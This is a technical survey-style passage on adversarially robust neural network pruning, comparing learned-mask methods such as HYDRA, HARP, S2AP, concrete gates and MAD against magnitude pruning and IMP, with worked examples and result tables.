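Magnitude pruning fixes each weight's score at $s_j = |\theta_j|$. HYDRA (Sehwag et al.) instead trains $s_j$ to minimise the adversarial loss.

HYDRA takes its scores from edge-popup, Ramanujan and colleagues' algorithm for finding an accurate subnetwork inside a network whose random weights never change. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes how a subnetwork of a random Wide-ResNet50 matched a trained ResNet34 on ImageNet. Edge-popup works at sparsities near 50% on clean images. For HYDRA, Sehwag and colleagues wanted robustness and up to 99% sparsity, so they started from an adversarially trained network and retrained the surviving weights after pruning.

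1. Adversarially train the dense network for 100 epochs, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a starting score proportional to its trained value.
3. For each batch of images, build a mask from the scores with the largest absolute values, keeping the same share of every layer.
4. Attack the masked network with PGD and compute the loss on the altered images.
5. Update the scores of all the weights, including those outside the mask, to lower that loss.
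6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 20 epochs, then fix the mask.
7. Fine-tune the surviving weights for another 100 epochs of adversarial training, starting from their trained values.

Step 5 has a technical problem. A small change in a score usually leaves the mask exactly as it was, and when a score does cross the cutoff the mask entry jumps. The true derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent would never move. HYDRA gets around this with the straight-through estimator, a rule that treats the step function as the identity when it computes gradients. By the chain rule,

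$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial(\theta_j m_j)}\cdot\theta_j\cdot\frac{\partial m_j}{\partial s_j} \;\approx\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial(\theta_j m_j)}\cdot\theta_j ,$$

because the estimator replaces the last factor with one. The first factor is usually nonzero even for a removed weight, since the loss would still change if that connection carried a little signal. Removed weights therefore keep receiving updates and can return, which IMP doesn't allow.

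Suppose the mask can keep two of a layer's four weights. The step size is 0.1, and the gradients of the loss with respect to the scores are 0, 1, −4 and 0.

| Weight | Score | In the mask | Gradient | New score | In the new mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0 | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | yes | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| 3 | 0.3 | no | −4 | 0.7 | yes |
| 4 | 0.1 | no | 0 | 0.1 | no |

The third weight replaces the second. The four weights have not changed, so ranking them by size would still give the old mask. HYDRA makes enough of these swaps that its final masks keep some small weights and prune larger ones.

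Optimising a mask can make a network much more robust without changing its weights. Sehwag and colleagues started with a VGG16 trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, which had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They searched it for a robust subnetwork at 50% sparsity, without fine-tuning, and found one with 43.5% accuracy under PGD. Adversarial training of the full network gives 51.9%.

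### HYDRA starts from weight size

HYDRA's starting scores in each layer are

$$s^{(0)} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{\text{fan-in}}}\cdot\frac{\theta}{\max|\theta|},$$

where the fan-in is the number of inputs to each unit in the layer. Within a layer, these scores put the weights in the same order as their sizes. If the search ran for zero epochs, HYDRA would be one-shot magnitude pruning, so the method is best thought of as magnitude pruning followed by 20 epochs of corrections.

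Sehwag and colleagues tested how much the starting order matters by replacing it with random scores, drawn in four standard ways. The table shows clean accuracy and then accuracy under 50 steps of PGD for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The dense network has 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% under PGD. For the random scores, the table gives results for the most robust of the four schemes, which differed by less than half a point.

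| How the network was made sparse | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA, scores from weights | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| One-shot magnitude pruning | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| HYDRA, random scores | 74.8 / 45.2 | 73.3 / 42.5 | 65.4 / 36.8 |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |

At 90% sparsity, learning the scores from a random start works worse than pruning by weight magnitude, and no better than training a sparse network from scratch. So at this sparsity most of the useful information in HYDRA's mask comes from the weight magnitudes, and the adversarial search adds 1.8 points of robust accuracy over magnitude alone.

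At 99% sparsity, random scores instead beat magnitude pruning by 2.7 points, and HYDRA with its usual initialisation beats it by 7.6. Weight size seems to be a decent guide to which weights to keep at 90% sparsity but a poor one at 99%.

Sehwag and colleagues searched for 20 epochs from every starting point and observed that the random ones converged slowly, with much smaller gradients. A longer search from random scores might catch up, in which case starting from the weights would speed up the search but not be necessary.

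The scale of the scores matters as well as their order. With the square-root factor, a VGG16 mask at 99% sparsity had 66.8% clean and 35.8% robust accuracy before fine-tuning. Without it, the figures were 57.9% and 31.6%, although both versions start with the same ranking. In a layer with 512 input channels and 3×3 filters, the factor is about 0.036, so the scores start between −0.036 and 0.036 instead of between −1 and 1. Much smaller updates can then change their ranking, which is probably why the scaled version learns more in the same number of steps.

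### What the search costs

HYDRA takes 220 epochs on CIFAR-10, compared with 200 for one-shot magnitude pruning with the same training before and after pruning. HYDRA's total is a fifth of what IMP needs to reach 89.3% sparsity and a tenth of what it needs for 99.1%, because HYDRA takes the same number of epochs however many weights it removes. The search can be shorter, since Sehwag and colleagues got large gains from as few as five epochs of it, but the gains became significant only once the search used about a tenth of the training images.

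The comparison slightly favours HYDRA, because one IMP search of 2,200 epochs covers 21 sparsities, while HYDRA needs a new search and new fine-tuning for each. Running HYDRA at all 21 would take $100 + 21 \times 120 = 2{,}620$ epochs. HYDRA also produces a compressed network rather than a ticket, since it continues from the trained weights.

### Learning the sparsity of each layer

HYDRA prunes the same share of weights from every layer. Sehwag and colleagues chose this to keep the search from stripping the fully connected layers, which hold most of the parameters. However, equal shares can leave small layers with too few weights. HARP, which Zhao and Wressnegger first presented in 2023 and describe in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2024), learns each layer's sparsity together with the scores.

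Each layer $l$ gets one additional trainable number $r_l$, its quota. The share of weights that the layer keeps is

$$a_l = a_{\min} + (1 - a_{\min})\,\sigma(r_l),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $a_{\min}$ is a tenth of the share that the whole network should keep. The layer then keeps that share of its highest-scoring weights. Nothing so far makes the network sparse, so HARP adds a penalty to the adversarial loss:

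$$c\cdot\max\left(\frac{\text{weights kept}}{a_t N} - 1,\; 0\right).$$

Here $a_t$ is the target share of weights to keep, $N$ is the number of weights, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the target is 99% sparsity and every layer starts by keeping 10% of its weights, the bracket starts at $0.10/0.01 - 1 = 9$. It falls to 1 when the network keeps 2% of its weights and to 0 at 1%, after which the penalty no longer encourages pruning. HARP raises $c$ in steps, so the early epochs mostly improve robustness and the later ones reach the target. HARP also trains each layer's quota with the straight-through estimator, using the combined gradients of all the mask entries in that layer.

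Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments let us separate the effect of the ranking rule from that of the layer-wise sparsity. In one version of HARP, they trained only the layer quotas and left the scores at their starting values, which amounts to ranking weights by size within each layer. They also tested HYDRA and Ye and colleagues' older method, Robust-ADMM, with layer quotas computed by LAMP, a formula based on weight sizes. Robust-ADMM itself ranks weights by size. All figures in the table are for CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity and show clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 10-step PGD.

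| Ranking within a layer | Layer-wise sparsity | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | none | 82.89 / 50.05 | 79.68 / 47.60 |
| Weight size (Robust-ADMM) | equal | 71.42 / 42.31 | 62.28 / 37.54 |
| Weight size (Robust-ADMM) | LAMP | 80.64 / 48.28 | 74.38 / 46.39 |
| Weight size (HARP, quotas only) | learned | 76.39 / 46.64 | 76.17 / 46.74 |
| Learned scores (HYDRA) | equal | 75.53 / 45.84 | 67.33 / 41.47 |
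| Learned scores (HYDRA) | LAMP | 80.16 / 50.07 | 76.75 / 47.96 |
| Learned scores (HARP) | learned | 80.25 / 50.36 | 78.58 / 48.71 |

At this sparsity, how the pruning is spread over the layers matters more than how the weights are ranked. On VGG16, giving HYDRA the LAMP shares raises its robust accuracy by 6.5 points. Replacing the size-based ranking with learned scores, with the LAMP shares in both cases, adds only 1.6 points, and that comparison isn't clean because Robust-ADMM also changes the weights while it prunes. Comparing HYDRA with a network-wide magnitude ranking at equal sparsity could therefore easily lead someone to credit the ranking rule with an effect of how the pruning is spread over the layers. The LAMP shares don't always help, though, and they made HYDRA worse on ImageNet with ResNet50.

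At 99.9% sparsity, the balance seems to shift towards the scores. On VGG16, HARP reached 28.02% robust accuracy with quotas alone, 34.03% with scores alone, and 37.36% with both. I would put less weight on this result because HARP with scores alone and equal layer shares is nearly the same method as HYDRA, which reached only 20.58%. The two are within about two points of each other at 99% sparsity, and Zhao and Wressnegger don't explain the gap of more than 13 points at 99.9%. Some detail of the training must have a large effect at that sparsity.

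Small layers probably cause the trouble at such sparsities. The competing method BCS-P kept two of the 1,728 weights in VGG16's first layer and performed no better than chance. HARP's lower limit wouldn't prevent this, because a tenth of 0.1% of 1,728 weights is less than one. HARP keeps the first and last layers comparatively dense because pruning them more heavily raises the loss.

### Why scores can be unstable

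The hard cutoff has another drawback. Suppose the cutoff falls between two weights with scores of 0.501 and 0.499. A tiny update swaps them, and in a network with millions of weights, very many scores sit close to the line. Piras and colleagues argue that this makes the choice of mask volatile, and that the final mask may depend on small accidents late in the search. Their remedy, S2AP, looks for scores that give a low loss even after someone shifts them slightly in the worst direction:

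$$\min_{s}\;\max_{z}\;\hat L\big(\theta \odot M(s+z,\,k)\big), \qquad \|z_l\| \le \rho\,\|s_l\| \ \text{ for every layer } l.$$

$M$ builds the mask from the top $k$ scores, $\hat L$ is the loss under attack, and $\rho$ is between 0.001 and 0.0075, depending on the network and dataset. The search now optimises the mask against adversarial changes to the scores as well as the images. After five ordinary epochs, each training step goes as follows.

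1. Attack the masked network with PGD, as in HYDRA.
2. Take one gradient step on $z$ to raise the loss, and shrink $z$ in any layer where it exceeds the limit.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the shifted scores $s + z$ and use it to update $s$.
4. Remove the shift.

With HYDRA on ResNet18 at 99% sparsity, S2AP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.10% to 37.24%. This result alone would be weak evidence, because the gain is smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs of either version (1.41 and 1.20 points). More convincingly, S2AP did better in 23 of the 24 such comparisons that Piras and colleagues made on CIFAR-10, which combined three networks, four sparsities and two pruning methods, though never by more than 1.31 points. They chose $\rho$ by the robust accuracy it gave, which would favour S2AP slightly.

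They also changed the fine-tuning, applying the same idea to the surviving weights, so the final figures don't isolate the effect of the mask. The accuracies before fine-tuning do isolate it, and some of those differences are much larger. On VGG16 at 99% sparsity, HYDRA's mask had 20.54% robust accuracy and the S2AP version had 29.67%. After fine-tuning, the gap was 0.85 points. A hundred epochs of adversarial training can evidently recover most of the robust accuracy lost to a bad mask, so comparing only fine-tuned networks will understate how much the masks differ.

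S2AP usually keeps the mask closer to the first one the search computes. Since the scores start from the weights, that first mask is close to the one magnitude pruning would choose, so part of the benefit may come from staying closer to a selection by weight size. The extra step adds about 15% to the time of the 20-epoch search, which is small compared with the 200 epochs of training around it.

### Hard concrete gates

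Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, took a different route. They replace the mask entry with a random gate whose value is often exactly 0 or exactly 1 but can also fall in between. Each weight has a trainable number $\log\alpha$, and a gate takes its value in three steps. The first draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

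$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right).$$

The second stretches the result so that it runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and the third clips whatever lies outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\bar s = 1.2\,s - 0.1, \qquad z = \min\big(1,\,\max(0,\,\bar s)\big).$$

The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the values concentrate near 0 and 1. Stretching pushes some values below 0, and clipping sets these to exactly 0. Without these two steps, this would be a plain concrete gate, whose values come close to 0 but never reach it, so no weight would be removed during training.

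Training minimises the expected loss plus a penalty on the expected number of nonzero gates. With frozen weights, the problem is

$$\min_{\log\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(\theta\odot z)\big] + \lambda\sum_j \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha_j - \beta\log\frac{0.1}{1.1}\right).$$

Each term of the sum is the probability that a gate is nonzero, which is a smooth function of $\log\alpha$ even though the count of nonzero weights isn't. This is an $L_0$ penalty, so unlike weight decay, it penalises every surviving weight equally, whatever its size. Louizos and colleagues trained the weights along with the gates, and assigned each gate to a whole neuron or filter because removing entire units saves computation on ordinary hardware. Later researchers have used such gates on individual weights, and on the language model BERT.

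After training, the gate is computed without noise as $\hat z = \min(1, \max(0, 1.2\,\sigma(\log\alpha) - 0.1))$. The table lists $\hat z$ for three values of $\log\alpha$, and the probability that the gate is open on a given training step when $\beta$ is 0.5.

| $\log\alpha$ | $\sigma(\log\alpha)$ | After stretching | Final gate | Chance of being open in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | −0.043 | 0 | 14% |
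| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.953 | 1.043 | 1 | 99% |

The first row shows why the noise is useful. Without it, a gate with $\log\alpha = -3$ would stay at zero and receive no gradient, so a weight pruned early could never return. With the noise, the gate opens on about one step in seven, and $\log\alpha$ rises if opening it lowers the loss.

The gate of 0.5 in the middle row halves the weight instead of keeping or removing it. Any gate with $\log\alpha$ between about −2.4 and 2.4 has a fractional value, so getting a true mask requires rounding, and the rounded network isn't quite the one that training optimised. The penalty also controls sparsity only indirectly. A higher $\lambda$ removes more weights, but an engineer who wants to remove exactly 90% of them has to try several values or add a cutoff at the end.

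The method does not require the loss to be computed on clean inputs. A robust version would use the adversarial loss inside the expectation, and its designer would have to choose whether PGD attacks the same random draw of the gates that the training step uses or an average over several draws. This choice does not arise in HYDRA, because its mask is fixed within each step.

### Two kinds of biased gradient

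Both techniques follow gradients that are wrong for the original problem, but in different ways. A simple example is a network with one frozen weight of 3, a target output of 1, and the loss $(3m-1)^2$. Removing the weight ($m=0$) gives a loss of 1 and keeping it ($m=1$) gives 4, so the best mask removes it.

The straight-through estimator uses the derivative $6(3m-1)$. When the weight is out of the mask, the derivative is −6, which raises the score until the weight enters. The derivative is then 12, which lowers the score until the weight leaves. The score keeps hovering around the cutoff, so the weight spends about a third of the steps in the mask and the final answer depends on when the search stops. This happens because the estimator takes the slope at one end and treats it as constant all the way to the other. In a layer with a million weights this is often a fair approximation, because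 each weight changes the output only slightly. It should get worse as sparsity rises and each remaining weight matters more.

Optimising a concrete gate follows the exact gradient of a smoothed problem, but a gate fixed at one third would bring the loss to zero, which no binary mask can do. At a high temperature, the gate's values cluster together and can settle near one third. Lowering the temperature moves most values close to 0 or 1, so the average loss approaches that of a binary mask. The temperature must stay above zero because the gradient would otherwise disappear.

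Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, criticise the straight-through estimator for its bias and describe the gradient of their own concrete gates as "unbiased" in one place and "only slightly biased" in another. Both descriptions can be defended, because the gradient is unbiased for the smoothed problem but somewhat biased for the problem that matters, which is choosing a mask of zeros and ones.

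They also list results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at about 98.6% sparsity, where edge-popup ended at 10% accuracy, which is chance level, and Gem-Miner reached 77.89%. By their account, Gem-Miner also relies on a straight-through estimator but doesn't fix each layer's sparsity in advance, so the estimator probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Edge-popup's fixed layer sparsities are the more likely cause, which fits Zhao and Wressnegger's results with HYDRA. However, Gem-Miner needed extensive tuning.

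### Gates on random weights

Tsayag and Lindenbaum used gates for edge-popup's original task, finding an accurate subnetwork among random weights that never change. Their gate is simpler than the hard concrete one. It adds Gaussian noise to a trainable number $\mu$ and clips the sum:

$$z = \max\big(0,\,\min(1,\,\mu + \epsilon)\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,\,0.5^2).$$

The probability of an open gate is $\Phi(\mu/0.5)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the penalty is the sum of these probabilities. Tsayag and Lindenbaum prefer Gaussian noise because the concrete distribution has heavier tails, which make its gradients noisier. When training ends, they keep every weight whose $\mu$ is positive. This rounding can change a gate's value substantially. For example, a gate with $\mu = 0.05$ averages about 0.22 during training and then becomes 1.

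In a Wide-ResNet50 with random weights, the method found a subnetwork with 88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90.5% sparsity. Tsayag and Lindenbaum compare this with edge-popup, which reached 88% at 50% sparsity and so kept about five times as many weights. But the user sets edge-popup's sparsity in advance, so this result doesn't show how sparse its subnetworks can be at that accuracy. Running edge-popup at 90% sparsity would have been a fairer test.

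Piras and colleagues used the adversarial loss to train scores on random weights for 20 epochs, without ever training the weights. A ResNet18 subnetwork at 90% sparsity reached 69.32% clean accuracy and 34.42% under AutoAttack, while HYDRA, with trained weights and fine-tuning, reached 80.85% and 46.76%. The approach did much worse on VGG16, with 23.36% and 13.17%. Some random networks evidently contain fairly robust subnetworks, but the two architectures' results differ so much that I wouldn't assume the method works on a new one without testing it.

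### Concrete Ticket Search against IMP

HYDRA and HARP produce compressed networks, so their results provide little evidence about whether a learned mask makes a better winning ticket than IMP. Arora and Teuscher tested this directly with Concrete Ticket Search, which looks for a ticket near the start of training.

1. Train the dense network briefly (7.5 epochs for ResNet-20) and freeze the weights.
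2. Give every weight the same probability of staying, equal to the share of weights that the ticket should keep.
3. For 160 epochs, draw a soft mask from plain concrete gates, run the masked network, and update the probabilities.
4. Keep the weights with the highest probabilities, up to the target number.
5. Train the subnetwork from the frozen early weights to the end.

The best version of the search minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the ordinary classification loss. This divergence measures how far the subnetwork's predicted probabilities are from those of the dense network at the same early point in training. It is used because a subnetwork that behaves like the dense network early on should also train like it. To reach the target sparsity, the method rescales the gradient of the sparsity term at each step to the same length as the gradient of the main objective,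 so $\lambda$ doesn't need tuning by hand.

Unlike HYDRA, this search does not use weight magnitudes to set its starting point, and every weight begins with the same probability of being kept. Its masks still carry information about individual weights. Accuracy fell when Arora and Teuscher randomly shuffled a finished mask within each layer, which preserves the layer-wise sparsity. The search also distributed the remaining weights across layers in similar proportions to IMP.

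Concrete Ticket Search and IMP both used rewinding to the same early step. In the main comparison, on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1.44% of its weights left, Concrete Ticket Search reached 80.26% clean accuracy after 320 epochs in total, while IMP reached 80.90% after 3,058 epochs (19 rounds). A shorter search, with 20 epochs instead of 160, still reached 79.04%. The next table gives accuracy and total time at other sparsities. For the sparser ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, Arora and Teuscher count an answer as correct if the right label is among the top three or top five guesses.

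| Network | Sparsity | Measure | Concrete Ticket Search | IMP with rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 98.2% | top guess | 81.7%, 7.9 min | 83.5%, 78.7 min |
| ResNet-20 | 99.3% | top guess | 74.0%, 7.9 min | 68.3%, 95.2 min |
| ResNet-20 | 99.7% | top guess | 58.8%, 7.9 min | 55.7%, 108.3 min |
| ResNet-50 | 90.0% | top guess | 66.3%, 20.7 h | 71.3%, 35.2 h |
| ResNet-50 | 99.0% | top three | 65.4%, 20.8 h | 60.5%, 59.1 h |
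| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | top five | 24.2%, 20.7 h | 6.7%, 82.6 h |

The learned mask gives higher accuracy at the highest sparsities and takes far less time throughout. Sehwag and colleagues' experiment showed the same pattern, with the advantage over pruning by weight size growing as the network shrank, although they tested adversarial robustness and this comparison measured only clean accuracy. The ResNet-50 figures probably exaggerate the advantage in accuracy. To keep IMP's running time manageable on that network, Arora and Teuscher removed 53.6% of the remaining weights in each round instead of 20%, and coarser cuts should give IMP worse masks. They also halved the length of their own mask search.

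Where the learned mask beats IMP, neither method finds a winning ticket. The dense ResNet-20 has 92.12% accuracy, far above the subnetwork's 74%. On ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity, where the dense network has 74.77% accuracy, IMP is five points ahead of the learned mask. Arora and Teuscher acknowledge that their method can't match the dense network at the sparsities where IMP can.

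## Why ranking weights by size can lose robustness

Concrete Ticket Search beat IMP on clean images at the highest sparsities, so a learned mask can outperform one chosen by weight size even without an attack. Under attack, ranking by weight size can fail in another way, which a classifier with three weights can illustrate.

### A classifier with three weights

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. Let the correct label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The margin $y\sum_j w_j x_j$ is positive when the answer is right, and a larger margin leaves more room for error. An attacker who may move every feature by up to $\epsilon$ does best to move each one against the label, which lowers the margin by $\epsilon|w_j|$ per feature:

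$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; y\sum_j w_j(x_j+\delta_j) \;=\; y\sum_j w_j x_j \;-\; \epsilon\sum_j |w_j|.$$

Let $a_j$ be the amount by which feature $j$ favours the right class on average. A positive weight $w_j$ adds $w_j a_j$ to the average clean margin and $w_j(a_j-\epsilon)$ to the average margin under attack. If $a_j$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, the weight lowers the margin under attack, and a larger weight lowers it more. The table gives examples for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

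| Weights kept | Size $w$ | Feature's average $a$ | Clean margin | Margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| B | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| B and C | | | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| All three | | | 0.50 | −0.05 |

Suppose the mask can keep only one weight. Ranking by size keeps A, which is the worst choice with or without an attacker. A mask that minimises the clean loss keeps B, and one that minimises the adversarial loss keeps C. A classifier that uses only C is more robust than the full classifier, whose average margin under attack is negative.

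If the mask may keep two weights, selecting by either the clean or the adversarial loss keeps B and C, while ranking by size keeps A and B, which gives a margin of −0.20 under attack. In this example, then, the choice of loss matters only at the higher sparsity, while the choice between size and loss matters at both sparsities. If the attacker's limit $\epsilon$ is below about 0.027, B has a larger margin under attack than C, so the clean and adversarial masks are the same.

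Training would produce weights like these if A were a weak but very steady feature. Suppose the features vary independently around their averages, with normally distributed noise. The most accurate weights on clean inputs are then proportional to $a_j/v_j$, where $v_j$ is the variance of feature $j$. Standard deviations of about 0.08, 0.24 and 0.89 for A, B and C give weights of 3, 2 and 0.5. Clean training gives A a large weight because A hardly varies, even though an attacker can shift it by five times its average value. With this noise, a classifier that uses only A is right on 60% of clean inputs and 16% of attacked ones. Clean and attacked accuracy are 69% and 53% for B alone, 67% and 63% for C alone, and 76% and 47% for all three together.

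Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, summarise an earlier theory that fits this example. In that theory, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the right label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives an attack. Adversarial examples, according to the theory, arise from features that are useful but not robustly useful, such as A.

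### Removing a weight from a deep network

In a deep network the weights don't contribute to the margin separately, so there is no such sum to read off. The usual substitute is a second-order expansion of the loss. Lee, Kim and Ro (2022), in *Masking Adversarial Damage*, trace it to Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method that LeCun, Denker and Solla published around 1990. If the weights change by $\Delta$, the loss changes by approximately

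$$L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta)\;\approx\; g^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Removing weight $j$ means setting $\Delta_j=-\theta_j$ and leaving the rest alone. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so the cost of the removal is about

$$\tfrac12\,H_{jj}\,\theta_j^2.$$

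Ranking weights by size gives the same order as ranking them by this increase in loss only if the curvature $H_{jj}$ is about the same for every weight. Otherwise, removing a smaller weight can increase the loss more than removing a larger one. For example, removing a weight of 1 with curvature 1 increases the loss by 0.5, whereas removing a weight of 0.5 with curvature 8 increases it by 1.

The adversarial loss has its own curvature matrix, so removing a weight can change the clean loss and the adversarial loss by different amounts, even though the weight's size is the same for both. If the network was trained only on clean images, it is at a minimum of the clean loss but probably nowhere near a minimum of the adversarial loss. The gradient term then stays in the expansion of the adversarial loss, and for some weights, such as weight A, it is negative enough that removing them lowers that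 loss.

Lee and colleagues argue that the gradient term also matters after adversarial training, since adversarially trained networks still get many attacked images wrong. This doesn't follow as stated, because the gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss even if the loss there is high. But that is the average gradient over the training set, and the gradient on a single batch generally won't be zero. Their method measures pruning's effect on the loss one batch at a time, so it has to account for the gradient term.

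The formula for a single weight also ignores the effect of removing many weights at once. If two weights of 1 carry the same signal, so that all four entries of their curvature matrix are 1, removing either one raises the loss by 0.5, but removing both raises it by 2, twice the sum of the separate increases. Ranking by size ignores this effect too, and such pairs must be common at 90% sparsity.

### Estimating the cost under attack

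Masking Adversarial Damage (MAD), the method in Lee and colleagues' paper, estimates these costs for the adversarial loss and includes some of the interactions.

1. Adversarially train the dense network and freeze its weights.
2. Attack a batch of images with PGD. Find a multiplier between 0 and 1 for every weight so that the loss on the attacked images falls, using 20 steps of gradient descent.
3. Compute the change that the multipliers $m^*$ made to the weights, $\Delta=-\theta\odot(1-m^*)$, and work out each weight's share of $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$.
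4. Average these scores over the training data and remove the weights with the lowest scores.
5. Adversarially train the surviving weights for 60 epochs.

Step 2 moves the network to a point where the adversarial loss on that batch is close to a minimum, so that the expansion around that point has no gradient term. Step 3 needs an approximation because VGG-16 has 14.7 million weights, so the full curvature matrix would have about 200 trillion entries. Lee and colleagues replace second derivatives with products of gradients, a common shortcut, and keep only the interactions between weights that feed the same output channel.

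If a weight's multiplier stays at 1, its entry in $\Delta$ and its score are both zero, so it is among the first weights MAD removes. A weight that its multiplier shrank can get a high score and stay. Lee and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the weight strongly affects predictions under attack. That may well be true, but the derivation doesn't explain why a network should keep a weight when shrinking it lowered the adversarial loss.

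An experiment with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 gives better support. At 90% sparsity, removing the lowest-scoring weights first gave 81.4% clean accuracy and 45.1% under AutoAttack. Removing the highest-scoring weights first gave 69.6% and 38.7%, slightly worse than a random mask (70.5% and 39.7%). So the scores contain information about which weights to keep. The results are less consistent at 99% sparsity, where the reversed order did better under AutoAttack (30.1%) than the random mask (28.4%), though both were well below the normal order (35.0%).

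MAD also did better than ranking by size. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity.

| Network | Dense | One-shot magnitude pruning | HYDRA | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 45.9 | 42.4 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 49.4 | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 52.7 | 48.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |

MAD's advantage over magnitude pruning ranges from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Some of this difference could come from uneven sparsity across layers rather than the ranking rule, because MAD ranks the whole network's weights together, whereas the magnitude baseline and HYDRA prune every layer equally.

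When Piras and colleagues re-ran published methods for their survey, they had trouble reproducing MAD and reported a shortfall of around five points on CIFAR-10. Their pruned VGG16 reached 39.80% under AutoAttack at 90% sparsity. But the dense network they started from reached only 40.30%, far below the 45.9% in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so most of the shortfall was there before any pruning. The difference between the dense networks is too small to explain the gap at 99% sparsity, where their VGG16 fell to 25.90% and Lee and colleagues' to 35.0%.

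### What the adversarial loss changes in a mask

HYDRA makes it easy to test whether weight size and the adversarial loss lead to different choices of weights, because its search starts with the weights ranked by size and then follows the adversarial loss. Sehwag and colleagues plotted histograms of the weights in a VGG16 before pruning and of the weights that magnitude pruning and HYDRA each kept at 99% sparsity. Magnitude pruning, by definition, kept only the largest. After 20 epochs of search, HYDRA had replaced some of these with smaller ones, though it still removed the very smallest.

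The histograms show that the masks differ, and HYDRA's mask led to higher robust accuracy. HYDRA also beat magnitude pruning when Sehwag and colleagues ran the same comparison with clean training throughout. On CIFAR-10, VGG16 reached 94.6% with HYDRA against 93.2% with magnitude pruning at 95% sparsity, and 90.4% against 86.1% at 99%. Ranking by size therefore makes some mistakes even without an attacker. The gains under attack were larger, at 3.5 and 7.6 points instead of 1.4 and 4.3, as one would expect if ranking by size did additional harm under adversarial training. It is hard to conclude more, because a point gained at 34% accuracy isn't equivalent to one gained at 86%.

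Sehwag and colleagues also varied the attacker's limit. When the limit was small, raising it widened the gap between the dense VGG16 and its magnitude-pruned version at 99% sparsity. The linear classifier behaves the same way, since the term $\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$ penalises large weights more heavily as $\epsilon$ rises.

The robust subnetwork that Sehwag and colleagues found in a cleanly trained VGG16, at 50% sparsity and without fine-tuning, came from a wider set of searches. They trained the network in three ways and searched each version for a subnetwork with high clean accuracy, and separately for one with high accuracy under PGD. (Randomized smoothing, the third kind of training, uses random noise to obtain a certified level of robustness.)

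| How the dense network trained | Clean accuracy of the subnetwork found for clean accuracy | PGD accuracy of the subnetwork found for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.0 | 43.5 |
| Adversarial training | 94.1 | 51.4 |
| Randomized smoothing | 93.7 | 48.8 |

Each figure belongs to a different subnetwork, and the table doesn't include the 43.5% subnetwork's accuracy on clean images. In the second row, removing half of the adversarially trained network's weights, without changing the others, raised clean accuracy from 82.7% to 94.1%. So a mask can also recover clean accuracy lost in adversarial training.

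Magnitude pruning of the cleanly trained network would use no adversarial examples, so any robustness in the result would be due to chance. HYDRA's search used adversarial examples for 20 epochs, and 50% sparsity allows more possible masks than any other level. The search is better described as a form of training that adjusts the mask instead of the weights.

### Robust subnetworks in untrained networks

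Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, went further and searched for subnetworks in networks with random weights. Like HYDRA, they learned importance scores with the straight-through estimator, training the scores for 160 epochs against seven-step PGD attacks on the masked network. Every layer kept the same fraction of its weights. They called the results Robust Scratch Tickets, although the weights are never trained, as they would be in a usual ticket.

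The random weights that worked best had the same absolute value throughout each layer, and only their signs were random. Weights within a layer therefore cannot be ranked by size, and any robustness in the subnetwork must come from which connections the mask keeps, given their signs.

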